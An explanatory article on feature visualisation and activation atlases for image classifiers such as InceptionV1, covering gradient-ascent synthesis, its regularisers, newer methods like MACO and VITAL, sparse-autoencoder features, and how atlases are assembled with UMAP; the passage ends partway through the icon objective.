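# Activation atlases, feature visualisation and decoder-based views of neural networks

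## Networks, activations and decoders

Feature visualisation is a group of techniques for picturing what the internal parts of an image-recognition network respond to. Between receiving a photograph and producing a label, the network represents each small region of the image as several hundred numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. Feature visualisation turns these numbers back into images. An activation atlas arranges thousands of these small synthetic images into a two-dimensional map of one layer of the network, with similar images close together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) introduced the format.

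Another group of techniques uses a decoder, or generator, which is a trained network that turns a list of numbers into an image. A researcher can keep the decoder's weights fixed, change the list, and compare the new image with the old one. The result is also a picture of something inside a network, but it can look quite different from the picture that feature visualisation gives for the same internal feature.

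### Inside an image classifier

Much of the research on feature visualisation examines a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network, which won that year's ImageNet classification challenge. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, and it was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. It is long out of date as a classifier, but it is useful for research because many people have studied the same neurons.

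InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter in the first layer is a 7-by-7 grid of weights. It moves across the image two pixels at a time, and at each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch matches the filter's pattern. An operation called ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. The first layer has 64 filters, so it turns the image into 64 grids of numbers, called channels, each 112 by 112. The next convolution applies its own filters to all 64 channels together, and later convolutions do the same with the channels they receive. Pooling layers between some of the convolutions keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halve the width and height of the grid.

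Nine "Inception modules", which researchers label mixed3a to mixed5b, follow these first steps. Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks the results. In mixed3a, the branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, 256 in total. At the top, the network averages the last grid over all positions and computes one score (a logit) per class. A softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

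| Layer | Grid of positions | Channels | Receptive field, pixels across |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 91 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 171 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 299 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 715 |

Since the same filters run at every position, a layer's output is a grid of vectors. Mixed4c has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and the values of its 512 channels at each position form that position's activation vector. A photograph therefore yields 196 activation vectors at mixed4c and 784 at mixed3b, and each represents a different, overlapping part of the scene. Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position, but many authors use "neuron" for the whole channel because the weights are the same at every position.

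An activation vector's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. The sizes in the last column of the table are calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths that Szegedy and colleagues list, along the path with the widest filters. From mixed4b onwards the receptive field is wider than the image, so in principle any pixel can influence some activation vectors there. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that in practice this influence follows a bell curve around the centre, and that the region with real effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. It is therefore reasonable to speak of "the patch" behind an activation vector, though the patch has no sharp edge and some of the surrounding context also affects the vector.

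### Directions and mixed-up neurons

An activation vector with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. The dot product *h · d* measures how far an activation vector *h* extends along a direction *d*. One can also push the vector along *d* to get *h + a d*, where *a* sets the size of the push. The best direction for measuring a property may not be the best one for producing it.

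Combinations of neurons are worth studying partly because they can be interpretable too. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes adding a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics and obtaining a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. The article also found that directions chosen at random often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

The stronger reason is that many neurons make poor units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Synthesised images show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, so the neuron is not picking up some subtle property that cats and cars share. Such neurons are polysemantic. They make computations harder to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five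 meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues suspected that polysemantic neurons result from what they called superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. This is geometrically possible because, although a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at exact right angles to one another, it has far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps between these directions do little harm if most features are absent from most images, but each neuron then contributes to several directions and becomes active for all of them.

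A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small extra network, which researchers train on activation vectors from the network under study, and it rewrites each vector as a sum:

h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector. The *d*s are directions from a learned dictionary that stays the same for all inputs, and each *c* is the activation of one dictionary feature for this particular *h*. The SAE's encoder computes the *c*s from *h*, and its decoder adds up the directions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the *c*s, and a coefficient sets the balance between them. The second penalty drives most of the *c*s to zero, so the decoder reconstructs each vector from only a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction has one meaning.

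Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tried this on the network's first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of channels they decomposed. Neuron 359 of mixed3b, for example, responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features, two that each detect a single curve and one that detects both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a fault of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on the *c*s. In these, the double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew. Gorton also found SAE features that detect curves at orientations to which no neuron responds.

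These examples are hand-picked, and the report, which Gorton calls very early, gives no systematic count of how often the splitting works. For mixed3a and mixed3b, the SAEs also covered only one branch of the module, on the assumption that a feature would sit within one branch. When Gorton later trained on all of mixed3b, even the feature most tied to the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its weight there, and many features seemed to spread across branches, so single-branch SAEs must miss some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with a variant that allows only a fixed number *k* of non-zero activations per vector. It also reported examples of superposition across layers, and left a display of all the features at once to future work.

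### Encoders and decoders

Up to any inner layer, InceptionV1 is an encoder that turns an image into a vector. A decoder maps a vector back to the kind of input it was encoded from. The SAE has both an encoder and a decoder, but its decoder returns an activation vector, which is no easier to look at than the original. The decoders used to make pictures return pixels, and three families of them are common.

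An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder rebuilds the image from the encoder's vector. Designers keep the pair from just copying pixels by, for example, making the vector much shorter than the image, or corrupting the input and training the pair to recover the clean version. The space of these vectors is called the latent space, and nearby points in it often decode to similar images. The widely used variational autoencoder (VAE) is also trained so that random points in its latent space decode to plausible images.

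A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. The GAN's latent space is the space of those random vectors, or of some intermediate vectors computed from them. A GAN has no encoder, so finding the vector that reproduces a given photograph is a separate problem.

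A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the network receives real images with varying amounts of random noise added and estimates that noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Most such models also accept a vector that steers the result, such as an encoding of a text description. Many denoise in the latent space of an autoencoder and decode to pixels at the end. The starting noise also affects the image, so the same steering vector gives different images unless the noise stays fixed.

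### Three ways to get a picture

Suppose *f(x)* is the activation of some feature when the network receives the image *x*. The feature may be a neuron, a channel, a class score, or the dot product with a direction. The oldest way to make a picture of it is to look for

the image x that maximises f(x).

Training a network uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight affects the error. The same calculation can measure how a small change in each pixel affects *f*. Gradient-ascent synthesis freezes the weights, starts from random noise, and repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises *f*. It searches for the input that drives the feature hardest, whether or not such an input ever occurs. The procedure tends to end in high-frequency noise, so in practice it needs additional constraints.

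*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method as activation maximisation, using small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to the class scores of a full ImageNet classifier. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) instead projected a neuron's activity on a real photograph back to the pixels responsible for it, which explains one response to one image and does not generate a new image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still used the same update rule as the early work, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design without convolutional layers.

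The search can also run inside a generator. Let *G* be a trained generator with frozen weights and *z* its input vector, and look for

the z that maximises f(G(z)).

The gradient now passes through the classifier and then the generator, and the optimisation changes *z* instead of changing pixels directly. It searches only the images that *G* can generate for the one that most excites the feature, so the results look far more like photographs. *Feature Visualization* points out that it may then be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

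In the remaining arrangement nobody searches for anything. Take an internal vector *h*, add a multiple *a* of a direction *d*, and let a frozen decoder *D* draw

D(h + a d).

This is the fixed-decoder view. It shows how the decoder's image differs from *D(h)*, the image without the change, when the vector moves a given distance along *d*. The formula no longer includes the function *f*, so the procedure doesn't check that the new image would excite the feature. The result also depends on the starting point *h*, since the same change may affect a face and a landscape differently. The method needs a decoder that accepts *h*. Either the direction belongs to a generator's own latent space, or someone has to train a decoder for the encoder's vectors, as with InceptionV1, which came without one.

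Erhan and colleagues found an early version of this contrast in 2009. One of their models, a deep belief network, could generate images as well as encode them, so they switched on a single unit, sampled images from the model, and compared these with the images that gradient ascent produced for such units. The samples could look like whole training examples, whereas the optimised images looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might represent the unit more accurately, because a sampled image also depends on all the other units involved in generating it.

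## Making an image by gradient ascent

Starting from random noise, gradient-ascent synthesis repeats one update to the image *x*:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here *η* is the step size and *f* is the objective, the quantity to be maximised. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each step changes all of them. The objective has many local maxima, so different noise can lead to different images, and the search is not guaranteed to find the best one. The search also has no natural end, so researchers generally fix the number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi used 1,000 for every image, and the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560.

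### Choosing what to maximise

For a single neuron, *f* is the activation of one channel at one position, so the pattern appears in one part of the image. For a whole channel, *f* is the sum of the activations at all positions, and the pattern tends to repeat across the image. For DeepDream images, *f* is the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer, and maximising it exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.

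The simplest objective for a direction *d* is its dot product with the activation vector, *h · d*, but this also grows when *h* gets longer. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes images for directions fitted to concepts such as "boat" and "horse", and divides the dot product by the length of *h* so that the objective depends only on the angle between *h* and *d*. Activation atlases use a compromise between these two objectives.

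Gradient ascent on a class score can maximise either the class's logit or the probability that softmax computes from the logits. Probability is the riskier target because it can rise without any new evidence for the class. If there are only two classes and both logits are 2, each class has a probability of 0.5. If the second logit falls to −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.98, although its own logit has not changed. *Feature Visualization* found that maximising logits gives better-looking images, but left open whether this is the reason. Softmax may just make optimisation harder, although a reformulation that is usually easier to optimise did not help.

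### Why plain ascent ends in noise

Without further constraints, gradient ascent produces an image full of fine speckle that strongly activates the unit but does not resemble anything recognisable. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit normally detects also appears, but the speckle dominates.

Part of the explanation is that small changes add up. Close to any given image, the objective is roughly linear, so its total change is the sum of 150,528 small contributions. The search can therefore increase the objective a lot through changes that a person would hardly notice, if each has the right sign. Photographs are mostly smooth, so training probably does little to constrain the network's response to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. The same weakness makes adversarial examples possible. These are photographs with barely visible changes that make a classifier give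 the wrong label. Zhu and Cangelosi used activation maximisation to produce such examples too.

The network's architecture also puts fine patterns into the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time across a 16-by-16 image. The filter's windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, and the gradient of the summed output is the filter repeated 64 times. An ascent step adds this grid to the image whatever the image contains.

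InceptionV1 has a milder version of the problem. Its first filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so some pixels connect to 16 of a filter's weights and others to only 12 or 9. The problem is worse in ResNet50, a later convolutional network with 50 layers. Some of its filters cover a single position and move two positions at a time, and *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that three quarters of such a filter's input therefore gets no gradient from it.

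Max-pooling has a similar effect, because only the largest value in each neighbourhood receives a gradient. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured more high-frequency power in the gradients of a ResNet50 with max-pooling than in those of one with average pooling, though the latter still had some. That work concerns heat maps for photographs, but gradient ascent adds up the same kind of gradient over hundreds or thousands of steps. *Feature Visualization* calls strided convolutions and pooling an important part of the cause of these high-frequency patterns, but says that the full cause is not understood.

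### Penalising fine detail

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for fine detail from the objective. Total variation, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another option is to blur the image slightly after every step. An image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and blurring in effect penalises higher frequencies more.

A toy example with only two waves shows how much depends on this penalty. Let *x₁* be the strength of a low-frequency wave and *x₂* the strength of a high-frequency one, and let the unit's activation be *w · x* with *w* = (1, 3), so that it is three times as sensitive to the fine pattern. Without a penalty, both strengths would grow for ever. With one, the search maximises

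w · x − ½ (p₁x₁² + p₂x₂²).

Setting the derivative for each wave to zero gives *xᵢ = wᵢ / pᵢ*. Equal penalties *p* = (1, 1) produce the image (1, 3), which is mostly fine detail. Penalties of (1, 9) produce (1, 1/3), which is mostly coarse. The unit is the same in both cases, but a person who saw only the second image would wrongly conclude that it responds more strongly to the coarse wave. The unit's activation is 10 for the first image and 2 for the second.

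Real penalties have the same drawback. Edges and fur are high-frequency too, so blurring removes them along with the noise. Some researchers get slightly better results with a bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas and preserves edges.

### Random shifts, rotations and scaling

Another remedy is to shift the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the shifts can build up. With the 2-by-2 filter, if the image shifts by a random number of pixels in both directions, each pixel is paired with all four weights equally often. Every pixel then has the same average gradient, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, and the grid disappears.

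*Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, and crops the padding. This also assumes that the feature does not depend on exact pixel positions. For photographs of objects, that seems safer than assuming that the feature contains little fine detail.

### Searching among frequencies instead of pixels

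The search can also use variables other than pixel values. In the Fourier parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts the waves that make up the image, and an inverse Fourier transform turns them into pixels at each step. *Feature Visualization* scales the frequencies so that they all have equal energy, which makes high-frequency waves slower to change. It also replaces red, green and blue with combinations of colours that are uncorrelated in the training images.

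Changing the variables does not change the objective or its maxima, so it is unclear whether this counts as a penalty. In the toy example with equal penalties (1, 1), we can write *x₂* as *z₂*/3 and take gradient steps in *z₂*. The gradient is then a third as large, and each change in *z₂* changes *x₂* by only a third as much, so the fine wave grows at a ninth of its former rate. With a step size of 0.5, two steps from zero give (0.75, 2.25) in the original variables and (0.75, 0.32) in the new ones. After 100 steps, the second search reaches (1.00, 2.99), almost the same answer as the first. The new variables therefore act like a frequency penalty if the search stops early, but make no difference if it runs long enough. In a real network, they may also change which local maximum the search reaches.

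The evidence in *Feature Visualization* fits both descriptions. Its images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the searches had not finished. The change of variables also seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy. Choosing the number of steps therefore partly means choosing how much fine detail to allow.

### Several images for one unit

Even a clean image shows only one extreme example of what excites a unit. To get several, *Feature Visualization* optimises a batch of images together and adds a diversity term that penalises similarity between their Gram matrices. To compute an image's Gram matrix, the method multiplies the responses of each pair of channels at every position and sums each pair's products across positions. The resulting table records which textures occur together but not where they occur.

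A single image for unit 143 of layer mixed4a has two eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images include some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggests that the unit mostly responds to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly support this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble a dog's coat. However, optimising images to differ can add unrelated things, such as eyes, and it doesn't divide a feature into the categories a person would choose. For example, the images for a unit that responds to balls don't separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls.

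### MACO: fixing how much of each frequency an image contains

The 2017 recipe works on InceptionV1 but often fails on deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) synthesised images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer and averaged their frequency content. The images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this with LeNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks. They suspect that scaling the frequencies only holds back the fine detail, which eventually appears when a network is deep enough.

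An image can be described as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). The MACO method sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. This halves the number of variables and prevents high-frequency energy from building up. The choice also relies on evidence from psychology that people recognise objects mainly from phase. The only random transformations MACO needs are added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average, and it ran for 256 steps. It can also average the gradients over the whole search to make a transparency mask, which hides the areas that the optimisation barely affected.

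To test MACO, Fel and colleagues made images for 500 classes from each of three networks and ran six other classifiers on them. For images from a ResNet, these classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of cases with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% with the older Fourier method. For images from a vision transformer, they did so in 48% to 84% of cases with MACO and 25% to 62% with the Fourier method. MACO's gains were much smaller on Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones in a network's feature space, so lower is better. MACO scored 313 compared with 318 for the ResNet, and 242 compared with 258 for the transformer. In a test with people, MACO's images helped participants predict a network's responses, while the Fourier images gave no significant advantage over having no images.

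Making the image more realistic lowers the activation, as in the toy example. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency mask, the crops and the noise in turn, the class logit rose from 5.1 to 11.7 while the FID worsened from 211 to 325. They also acknowledge that a realistic image may not be a good explanation. MACO rules out pictures with frequencies that photographs rarely contain, but they note that a picture of a spurious feature might need those frequencies.

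### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching. The method collects about 50 reference images and searches for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

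Suppose a channel has the values 2, 9, 8 and 7 at four positions in the synthetic image. In the references, the sorted values average 0, 0, 1 and 6. VITAL pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the four positions are 0, 6, 1 and 0, and the loss is the mean squared difference, 27.75 here. The synthetic image has high values almost everywhere, as happens when a pattern repeats. Minimising the loss moves the 8 towards 1 and the 7 towards 0, but the 9 only towards 6, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would raise all three.

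Matching activations also copies things that merely accompany the feature. Photographs that activate a neuron for birds' beaks may often also contain grass. For inner neurons, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the target neuron. It calculates this relevance using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a neuron's activation back through the network and assigns earlier activations a share of it. VITAL also keeps a small total-variation penalty and random jitter.

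Görgün and colleagues measured how often the network under study assigned the class images to their intended classes, and how often CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, did so. They compared VITAL with the two methods already described and with DeepInversion, an earlier method for class images that, like VITAL, uses statistics of real features.

| Images | ResNet50: same network | ResNet50: CLIP | ViT-L-32: same network | ViT-L-32: CLIP |
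| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | – | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – | 65.8% |

(ViT-L-32 is a large vision transformer.) VITAL has a large lead on CLIP, which was not used to make the images. The scores for MACO are harder to interpret. In the test by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised most of MACO's ResNet images, whereas here even the network used to make the images recognised fewer than a third. The networks and image sizes differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests MACO is sensitive to its settings.

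VITAL also has an advantage because its reference images already contain the features it is meant to visualise. When Görgün and colleagues chose reference images without regard to class or activation, the generated pictures became incoherent. When they added 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but the ResNet50 still classified 99.9% of them as intended. The network's own classification is therefore a weak check on whether a picture contains only what belongs to the class.

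Synthetic images excite inner neurons only slightly more than real photographs do, if at all. Görgün and colleagues took 90 neurons in ResNet50 and compared synthetic images with the 50 photographs that excite each neuron most. On their measure, a score above 0.5 means that the synthetic images tend to excite the neuron more. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO explicitly maximise activation, yet their images tended to excite the neurons less than the best photographs did, possibly because of the constraints that keep the images readable.

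They also ran two studies with people. In the first, 58 participants rated how well class images fitted a word and how well neuron images fitted the patches that excite the neuron. They also described some class images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The second task favours VITAL because its images imitate such patches. The free descriptions are better evidence, since participants had no label to guide them. The median score for similarity in meaning between the description and the true label was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion.

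In the second study, 42 participants used the images to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit. For nine inner neurons, they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. These differences are small, and the task may be easy even without the images. In a pilot for a similar test by Fel and colleagues, people who saw no synthetic images were right 83% of the time.

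VITAL also renders some images badly, including complex scenes such as an ambulance and the structure of a Persian cat's face. Its loss ignores where activations occur in the grid. Its images of some of the transformer's classes, including the scorpion, are unrecognisable. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make an image for a class and two to three minutes for an inner neuron, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

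A deeper disagreement concerns what the picture is for. According to *Feature Visualization*, one reason to synthesise images is to separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it in photographs. VITAL reintroduces photographs and relies on relevance scores to remove what merely accompanies the response. When Görgün and colleagues applied these scores to the class "agaric", only the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spore print remained. They describe this as a trade-off, since the whole mushroom is easier for people to recognise but the partial one is more faithful to the network's reasoning. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects more broadly that any hand-designed regulariser, including those in MACO and VITAL, may add biases from outside the network. The toy example supports this objection in principle, but it cannot show how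 large the bias is for any particular image.

### Gradient ascent on sparse-autoencoder features

Gradient ascent is still common, often applied to groups of neurons or learned directions instead of single neurons. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to maximise the summed activation of the neurons that contribute to a prediction. SAE features can also be targets, because their activations are functions of the image.

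In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on the 512 values that ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, computes just before its class scores. The network had been adapted to ten easily distinguished classes. To picture a feature, Flovik passed an image through the network and the SAE's encoder, and adjusted the image to maximise the feature's activation minus penalties for total variation and large pixel values. Flovik also padded, jittered, scaled and rotated the image at each step. Almost all of these techniques date from 2017 or earlier. For a feature linked to golf balls, round shapes emerged from the noise first, then the dimpled texture.

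Flovik judged this image by eye. Stronger evidence that such features matter comes from editing the classifier's weights. When he suppressed the feature linked to churches, accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. The edit and the image test slightly different things, because the edit uses the feature's decoder direction, while the image shows what raises the dot product with its encoder direction, since the encoder is linear. Features in this SAE can also take strongly negative values, which this objective doesn't visualise.

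Researchers now use the same approach outside everyday photographs. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies gradient ascent in Fourier space to the SAE features of a convolutional network for images of patients' neurons. It also shows the 20 real images that activate each feature most, so readers can check the synthetic image against them.

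## How the activation atlas was built

Gradient ascent makes images of one feature at a time, and someone has to choose the feature first. Mixed4c alone has 512 channels, and every weighted combination of them is another candidate. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues instead collected the activation vectors that photographs produce and made synthetic images of those vectors. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet. The 26 letters are enough to write English, but a list of common words gives a much better idea of what people express with it.

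The activation atlas combined two main techniques that researchers had already used: arranging photographs on a map according to a network's activations, and synthesising images for whole activation vectors.

### Earlier maps and grids

In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy ran 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through a convolutional network and recorded 4,096 values for each one from the last layer before the class scores. He then displayed each photograph at the position given by t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. A second version fills each cell of a square grid with the nearest photograph, which over-represents the corners because the original cloud of points is roughly circular.

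No flat map can reproduce all the distances in a 4,096-dimensional space. Karpathy therefore also drew lines between neighbouring photographs, coloured from black where their vectors are close to bright red where they are far apart. Activation atlases have no such lines. The main weakness of Karpathy's map is that it shows only the inputs. If two photographs of dogs on grass are neighbours, a viewer can't tell whether they are close because of the dogs or the grass.

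In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) used maps of this kind to improve the synthetic images of single units. Photographs of bell peppers include red, green and cut-open peppers, and ordinary gradient ascent on the class tends to mix them in one image. For each class, Nguyen and colleagues computed 4,096 activations per photograph for about 1,300 training photographs. They reduced these to 50 values with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and then to two with t-SNE. They then divided the map into ten clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. They averaged the pixels of the 15 photographs closest to each centre and started gradient ascent from this average instead of from noise.

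For the "movie theater" class, the method produced separate images of the seats and stage inside, the front of the building by day, and the front by night. It also works for neurons inside the network, using the 1,000 validation images that activate each neuron most. It already combines a map, averages and image synthesis, but it averages pixels rather than activation vectors and still optimises each image to activate one unit.

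The more direct forerunner is the activation grid, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. For a given photograph, they synthesised a small image for each activation vector in a layer and placed it at that vector's position in the grid. They could also scale each image's area by the length of its vector to show how strongly the layer responded there.

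The accompanying notebook, *Activation Grids*, applies this to the 196 activation vectors of a photograph at layer mixed4d. Its simplest version maximises the dot product with each vector separately, and the results can be incoherent, with some dogs' snouts facing left and others right. An improved version finds six patterns of activation that the vectors share, and lets the images for similar vectors share some of their variables. Each image also has variables of its own, so the search could still reach any image, but it finds similar ones more easily. Some of the similarity between neighbouring images in such a grid therefore comes from how the search is set up.

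An activation grid covers only one photograph. A person can study a few grids but not a million, so Carter and colleagues needed a way to combine them.

### Sampling a million vectors

Carter and colleagues ran one million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through InceptionV1. From each photograph, they kept the activation vector at a single random position in the layer they wanted to map. They avoided positions at the edges of the grid because filters there extend beyond the image and cover padding instead of pixels.

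The sample contains one activation vector per photograph, or about one in 200 of the 196 million that a million photographs produce at mixed4c. The article doesn't explain this choice, but it prevents overlapping patches of the same scene from filling the map with near-duplicates. The sampled vectors form a table with one million rows and, for mixed4c, 512 columns.

An atlas can show only combinations of neurons that occur in the sampled photographs. Carter and colleagues used training photographs because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognise. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, and their reference notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, uses that number. Using 100,000 vectors instead of a million matters most for rare patterns. If a pattern occurs in one patch out of 10,000, the larger sample will include about 100 examples of it and the smaller one about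 ten.

### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Carter and colleagues then gave each vector a position on a flat map, using UMAP for whole layers and t-SNE for atlases of single classes. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), who introduced UMAP, distinguish methods that try to preserve distances throughout the data, such as PCA, from methods that favour short distances over long ones, such as t-SNE. UMAP also works from each point's nearest neighbours.

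For each vector, t-SNE turns the distances to the other vectors into probabilities, which are high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant vectors. It also calculates probabilities from the distances between points on the map, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. Separating two close neighbours increases the mismatch much more than placing two distant vectors a little too close.

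UMAP builds a network of neighbours instead, a difference that *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) also emphasises. For each vector, it finds the *k* nearest neighbours and gives the link to each one a weight:

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here *d* is the distance to that neighbour and *ρ* is the distance to the closest neighbour, whose link therefore has a weight of 1. UMAP sets *σ* separately for each vector so that its *k* weights add up to log₂ *k*. If *k* is 4 and the neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. If another vector's neighbours lie at distances 10, 20, 30 and 40, *σ* is ten times as large and the weights are the same. The weights therefore depend little on whether a vector sits in a crowded or a sparse part of the space.

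The link between two vectors can have a different weight from each side, *a* and *b*, and UMAP merges these into *a + b − ab*. Weights of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, become 0.6. UMAP then places all the points on the map and adjusts their positions in many small steps. Linked points attract each other, more strongly when the link's weight is higher, and randomly chosen pairs repel each other. Sampling these pairs saves a great deal of time, because a million points form about 500 billion pairs.

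Points that are close together on the finished map were usually close together in the original space. The distance between two widely separated groups is much less informative, and one centimetre can represent different distances in different parts of the map. McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP "arguably" preserves more of the large-scale structure than t-SNE, and they report that it is faster. UMAP's running time depends mainly on the search for nearest neighbours. They cite earlier tests of their search method in which the time grew roughly with the number of points to the power 1.14, so ten times as many vectors would take about 14 times as long to search.

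The map also depends on UMAP's settings. Raising *k* preserves more of the overall picture but loses fine detail. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on colours drawn uniformly at random, which have no real groups, low values of *k* made the random variation look like structure. Another setting controls how tightly points can pack together, and they consider it essentially a matter of appearance.

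### Averaging the vectors in each cell

Carter and colleagues then drew a square grid over the map and averaged the original activation vectors in each cell, channel by channel, so an average at mixed4c again has 512 values. The two-dimensional positions only determine which vectors go into each average.

Each average becomes the target for one icon. Carter and colleagues could also scale an icon by the number of vectors in its cell. A large icon in an atlas therefore represents a common combination of activations, unlike in an activation grid, where size shows the strength of the response. The number of vectors also depends on how tightly UMAP has packed that part of the map, so it is an imperfect measure of how common a combination is.

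The right number of cells is partly arbitrary, like the number of bars in a histogram. Large cells can average away important features, while small cells mean more icons to compute and look at. In some of the atlases, Carter and colleagues tied the grid to the zoom level, so that zooming in replaces each icon with several more detailed ones.

### An objective that favours the right angle

To make an icon, Carter and colleagues start with the cell's average *v* and search for an image whose activation vector *h*, at one position, points in a similar direction. They call this feature inversion, although the search doesn't require *h* to equal *v*. They use the random image transformations from *Feature Visualization* to suppress noise, but they change the objective to

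(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

where *‖h‖* is the length of *h*. This is the dot product multiplied by the *n*th power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

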